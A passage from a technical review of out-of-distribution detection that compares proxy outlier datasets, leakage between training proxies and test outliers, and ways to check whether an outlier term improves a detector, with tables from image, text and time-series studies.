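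The discriminator accepts only 0.04% of held-out OpenImages photographs, so it has learned its training task almost perfectly. It probably relies partly on differences between the two collections that are unrelated to what the images show. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so its images lack the traits that distinguish OpenImages photographs. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the shift between datasets. The SCOOD benchmark counters it by mixing in-distribution samples into the proxy pool. As in class ratio estimation, the mixing leaves the ideal ranking unchanged, so any benefit must come from what a network learns from a finite sample.

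### Closer and more distant proxies

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the test with two other proxies: 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, and photographs of house numbers. The table gives FPR95 on the near outliers, in per cent.

| Known data and outliers | Proxies | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Background class, s1 | Shared discriminator, s1 | Discriminator and classifier, s2 |
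|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.91 | 26.12 | 24.75 | 24.70 | 24.15 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 60.43 | 54.05 | 72.00 | 77.50 | 58.80 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 62.91 | 60.55 | 55.16 | 77.04 | 60.84 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 81.97 | 79.77 | 81.61 | 82.47 | 80.95 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 80.55 | 84.64 | 93.94 | 95.25 | 82.71 |
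| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 81.97 | 83.32 | 91.05 | 95.00 | 82.44 |

The paper prints the plain classifier's results for the house-number test under the wrong column headings. The table above restores the correct ones.

Changing the proxies from OpenImages to Tiny Images lowers the discriminator's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 77.50% to 24.70%. The training also differed slightly, but the plain classifier's result hardly changed, so the proxies must account for most of the improvement. When the in-distribution and outlier datasets are swapped, the discriminator only matches the plain classifier even with Tiny Images, so proxies from the right source don't guarantee success on near outliers.

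House numbers are easy to distinguish from CIFAR images, and a discriminator trained with them as outliers rejects every held-out house number. But it accepts every image of uniform noise. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it accepts an average of 72.95% of outliers across the seven other test sets, compared with 66.36% for the plain classifier. Oddly, the background class's s1 score still beats the plain classifier on CIFAR-100 images.

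The same mismatch may also be a problem for text. That would help to explain why FLatS gained least on Banking77, where the outliers are much more like banking queries than like Wikipedia articles.

### Why class confidence limits the damage

For proxies with density ratio r_q(x), the ideal s1 is 1/[1 + λ r_q(x)], where λ is the weight of the proxies in training. It never exceeds 1, and it approaches 1 for any input unlike the proxies. In the three-Gaussian example with λ = 1, s1 is 0.989 at 0, the centre of the known data, and 0.999999 at 3, the centre of the real outliers. The outlier wrongly scores higher, but only by about 1%. If the classifier's confidence is even 2% lower at 3 than at 0, in relative terms, multiplying s1 by that confidence corrects the order.

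Adding a log-ratio to another score gives no such protection. The proxy's log-ratio is −4.5 at 0 and −13.5 at 3, so the other score would have to offset a difference of 9. A developer who is unsure of the proxies should therefore prefer a bounded outlier term.

The CIFAR results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100 images, the combined score s2 accepts 58.80% of outliers, and the softmax probability of the same network's classifier accepts 58.61%, so adding the discriminator doesn't help there but does little harm. On house numbers, combining the two lowers FPR95 from 28.00% for the classifier to 8.56%, so the detector keeps much of the discriminator's benefit where the proxies are informative. The protection depends on the classifier being less confident about outliers. In the reverse pairing, the classifier is confident about most outliers, and s2 still accepts 82.71%.

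Reducing the proxies' weight, λ, can also improve detection of near outliers. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 48.37% at λ = 0.1, 54.05% at λ = 1 and 55.99% at λ = 2. Over the same range, the share of accepted OpenImages photographs fell from 12.60% to 1.67%. More weight made the network better at rejecting proxies but worse at rejecting near outliers. These are single runs, and a smaller weight doesn't always help. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised FPR95 on house numbers from 47.36% to 70.29%.

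### Leakage between proxies and test outliers

If the proxies and the test outliers come from the same source, a test measures how well the detector recognises that source. The discriminator trained on house numbers would look perfect if house numbers were also the only test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues leave OpenImages out of their averages for this reason. Removing duplicate images is not enough to prevent leakage. They excluded CIFAR images from the Tiny Images proxies, but the remaining proxies still shared an origin with the test outliers.

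A test can also be easy because the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Another experiment used nine groups of ImageNet animals as the known data and the rest of ImageNet as proxy outliers. The discriminator's FPR95 was 0.24% on aircraft and 0.04% on cars, compared with 50.23% and 73.20% for a plain classifier. ImageNet has classes for both aircraft and cars, so the discriminator had seen such objects labelled as outliers during training. A developer who expects aircraft can reasonably train on aircraft, but these results do not predict performance on unexpected objects.

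In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) designed a protocol that keeps proxies and test outliers apart. It covers 158 time-series datasets, such as heart signals and body movements, from two public archives, UCR (single-channel recordings) and UEA (multi-channel recordings). Each dataset serves in turn as the known data. Other datasets of the same type count as near outliers, and datasets of other types count as far outliers. For example, if the known data are heart signals, other heart-signal datasets are near outliers. When the test uses near outliers, the proxies come only from the far group, and vice versa.

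The HyperTF detector learns features from the signal and its frequencies, and scores them with Mahalanobis++, which is the Mahalanobis distance computed on length-normalised features. MixOE blends proxy outliers with known data to make them more varied. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Training | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 12.91 | 2.12 | 6.05 | 3.30 |
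| With proxies | 12.56 | 1.90 | 4.94 | 4.21 |
| With proxies and MixOE | 12.54 | 1.92 | 4.88 | 3.03 |

Without leakage, the proxies make little difference. They help in three of the four tests, by at most 1.1 points, and worsen results in the fourth, where they come from the smaller, less varied near group. Almost all of the decline in that test occurs in a mixed group of less common data types, where FPR95 rises from 1.32% to 5.55%. The proxies also lower the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the known classes, from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

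Some leakage may remain even here. The protocol stretches or shrinks every outlier sequence to the length of the known data and repeats or drops channels where necessary, so proxies and test outliers can share artifacts of this processing. Training also resamples the known sequences, which hides some of these artifacts, but it does not repeat their channels.

### Breadth, amount and similarity

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that no finite training procedure can guarantee detection of every possible outlier if nothing restricts what outliers may be. Choosing a proxy for the outliers imposes such a restriction. The usual advice is to use a large, varied sample of natural images, but recent results suggest that the right kind of variety depends on the task.

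*RODEO* (2025) compares Gaussian noise, ImageNet photographs and outliers generated to suit each dataset. The table gives detection performance in per cent, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Gaussian noise | ImageNet | Adapted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Industrial products | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
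| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |

ImageNet works as well as the adapted outliers on photographs of everyday objects. On brain MRI scans it is much better than noise but worse than the adapted outliers, and on head CT scans it is barely better than noise. ImageNet is highly varied, but it consists of photographs, none of which resemble an abnormal scan. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that outlier exposure failed on handwritten digits because digits differ so much from natural images. Similarity does not explain every result, though, since ImageNet does slightly better than the adapted outliers on industrial products.

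A broad set of proxy outliers may help with near outliers when it includes images similar to the known classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used ImageNet-21K as the proxy for an ImageNet classifier. Its method, RecOE, had an FPR95 of 41.2% on near outliers, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++ without proxies. On far outliers it was slightly worse, at 31.5% against 27.9%. OpenImages proxies had the opposite effect on near outliers. ImageNet-21K has so many classes that some of the test outliers may have shown the same kinds of object as the proxies.

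Fine-tuning complicates the comparison because it also raised the classifier's accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%. With the network fixed and only the two subspaces learned, average FPR95 on the main test sets was 46.8%, against 49.5% for Mahalanobis++ on the same network, and AUROC differed by at most 0.1 points. Ordinary outlier exposure, with the same proxies and a fine-tuned network, had an FPR95 of 61.9%. Another test used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as proxies. RecOE had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but also a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). That test had no proxy-free baseline, so it cannot show whether the narrower proxies helped either method.

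Adding more proxies does not always help if some carry the wrong label. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used a chatbot to list objects that would be unusual in a street and an image generator to paint them into driving scenes. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, the generator sometimes drew another car, which would have taught the detector that cars are outliers. A second model found such failures and restored the original images, leaving 11% fewer outliers than attempted replacements. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more than the number of outliers or what they depict. Similar surroundings still seem to matter, since the best average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds and locates objects, was 57.6% on obstacles filmed from a vehicle but 29.4% on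 web photographs with other viewpoints.

Suitable proxies can be scarce, as Hofmann and colleagues note of recordings of faulty machines, so some methods make proxies from the known data. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start halfway between two classes in feature space and move step by step away from both, rejecting points that look too much like known data. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take features from parts of the training images where the classifier gives the correct class a very low probability, and train the network to respond weakly to them. Neither method adds outside information about outliers. The first assumes that outliers lie between or around the known classes, and the second that they look like the backgrounds of known images.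 Both assumptions can be useful, but, as with a collected proxy, the real outliers may be different.

### A test before adding an outlier term

An operator can check the proxies before changing a working detector. Suppose a bank has 200 real queries that its chatbot could not handle, sorted by kind, such as unsupported banking services, insurance and football. It should keep these queries, and anything else from the same sources, out of the proxies. A bank with no such queries can retrain the chatbot without some of its intents and use queries for those intents as near outliers.

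The first check is whether the proxy term adds information to the existing detector. The bank can compute the term's AUROC on known queries and outliers that the detector scores nearly the same. A value above 50% means that the term separates inputs the detector cannot. In the three-Gaussian example, the density score cannot distinguish inputs near 1.5 from those near −1.5. The known inputs are split equally between the two, while almost all the outliers are near 1.5. On these inputs, the true outlier density has an AUROC of 75%, and the wrong proxy has 25%. The bank could repeat the check using its own queries, reworded at random, as the proxies. If they do as well as the real proxies, the bank may not need outlier data.

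The second check compares complete detectors. The bank should choose the weight of the new term using one kind of outlier and test it on another, as in the time-series protocol. After adding the term, it should reset the threshold so that both versions accept 95% of the same held-out known queries. It should then count the outliers on which the two versions disagree. If the new version catches 18 that the old one missed but misses 8 that the old one caught, FPR95 on the 200 queries falls by 5 points. If the term made no difference, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 4% of the time.

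The bank should do this count separately for each kind of outlier, because the average can improve while the bank loses money. Suppose the new term catches 30 more questions about football but misses 5 more requests for unsupported banking services. If a wrong answer costs £1 for a football question and £20 for a banking request, the bank saves £30 but loses £100, even though its overall FPR95 has improved.
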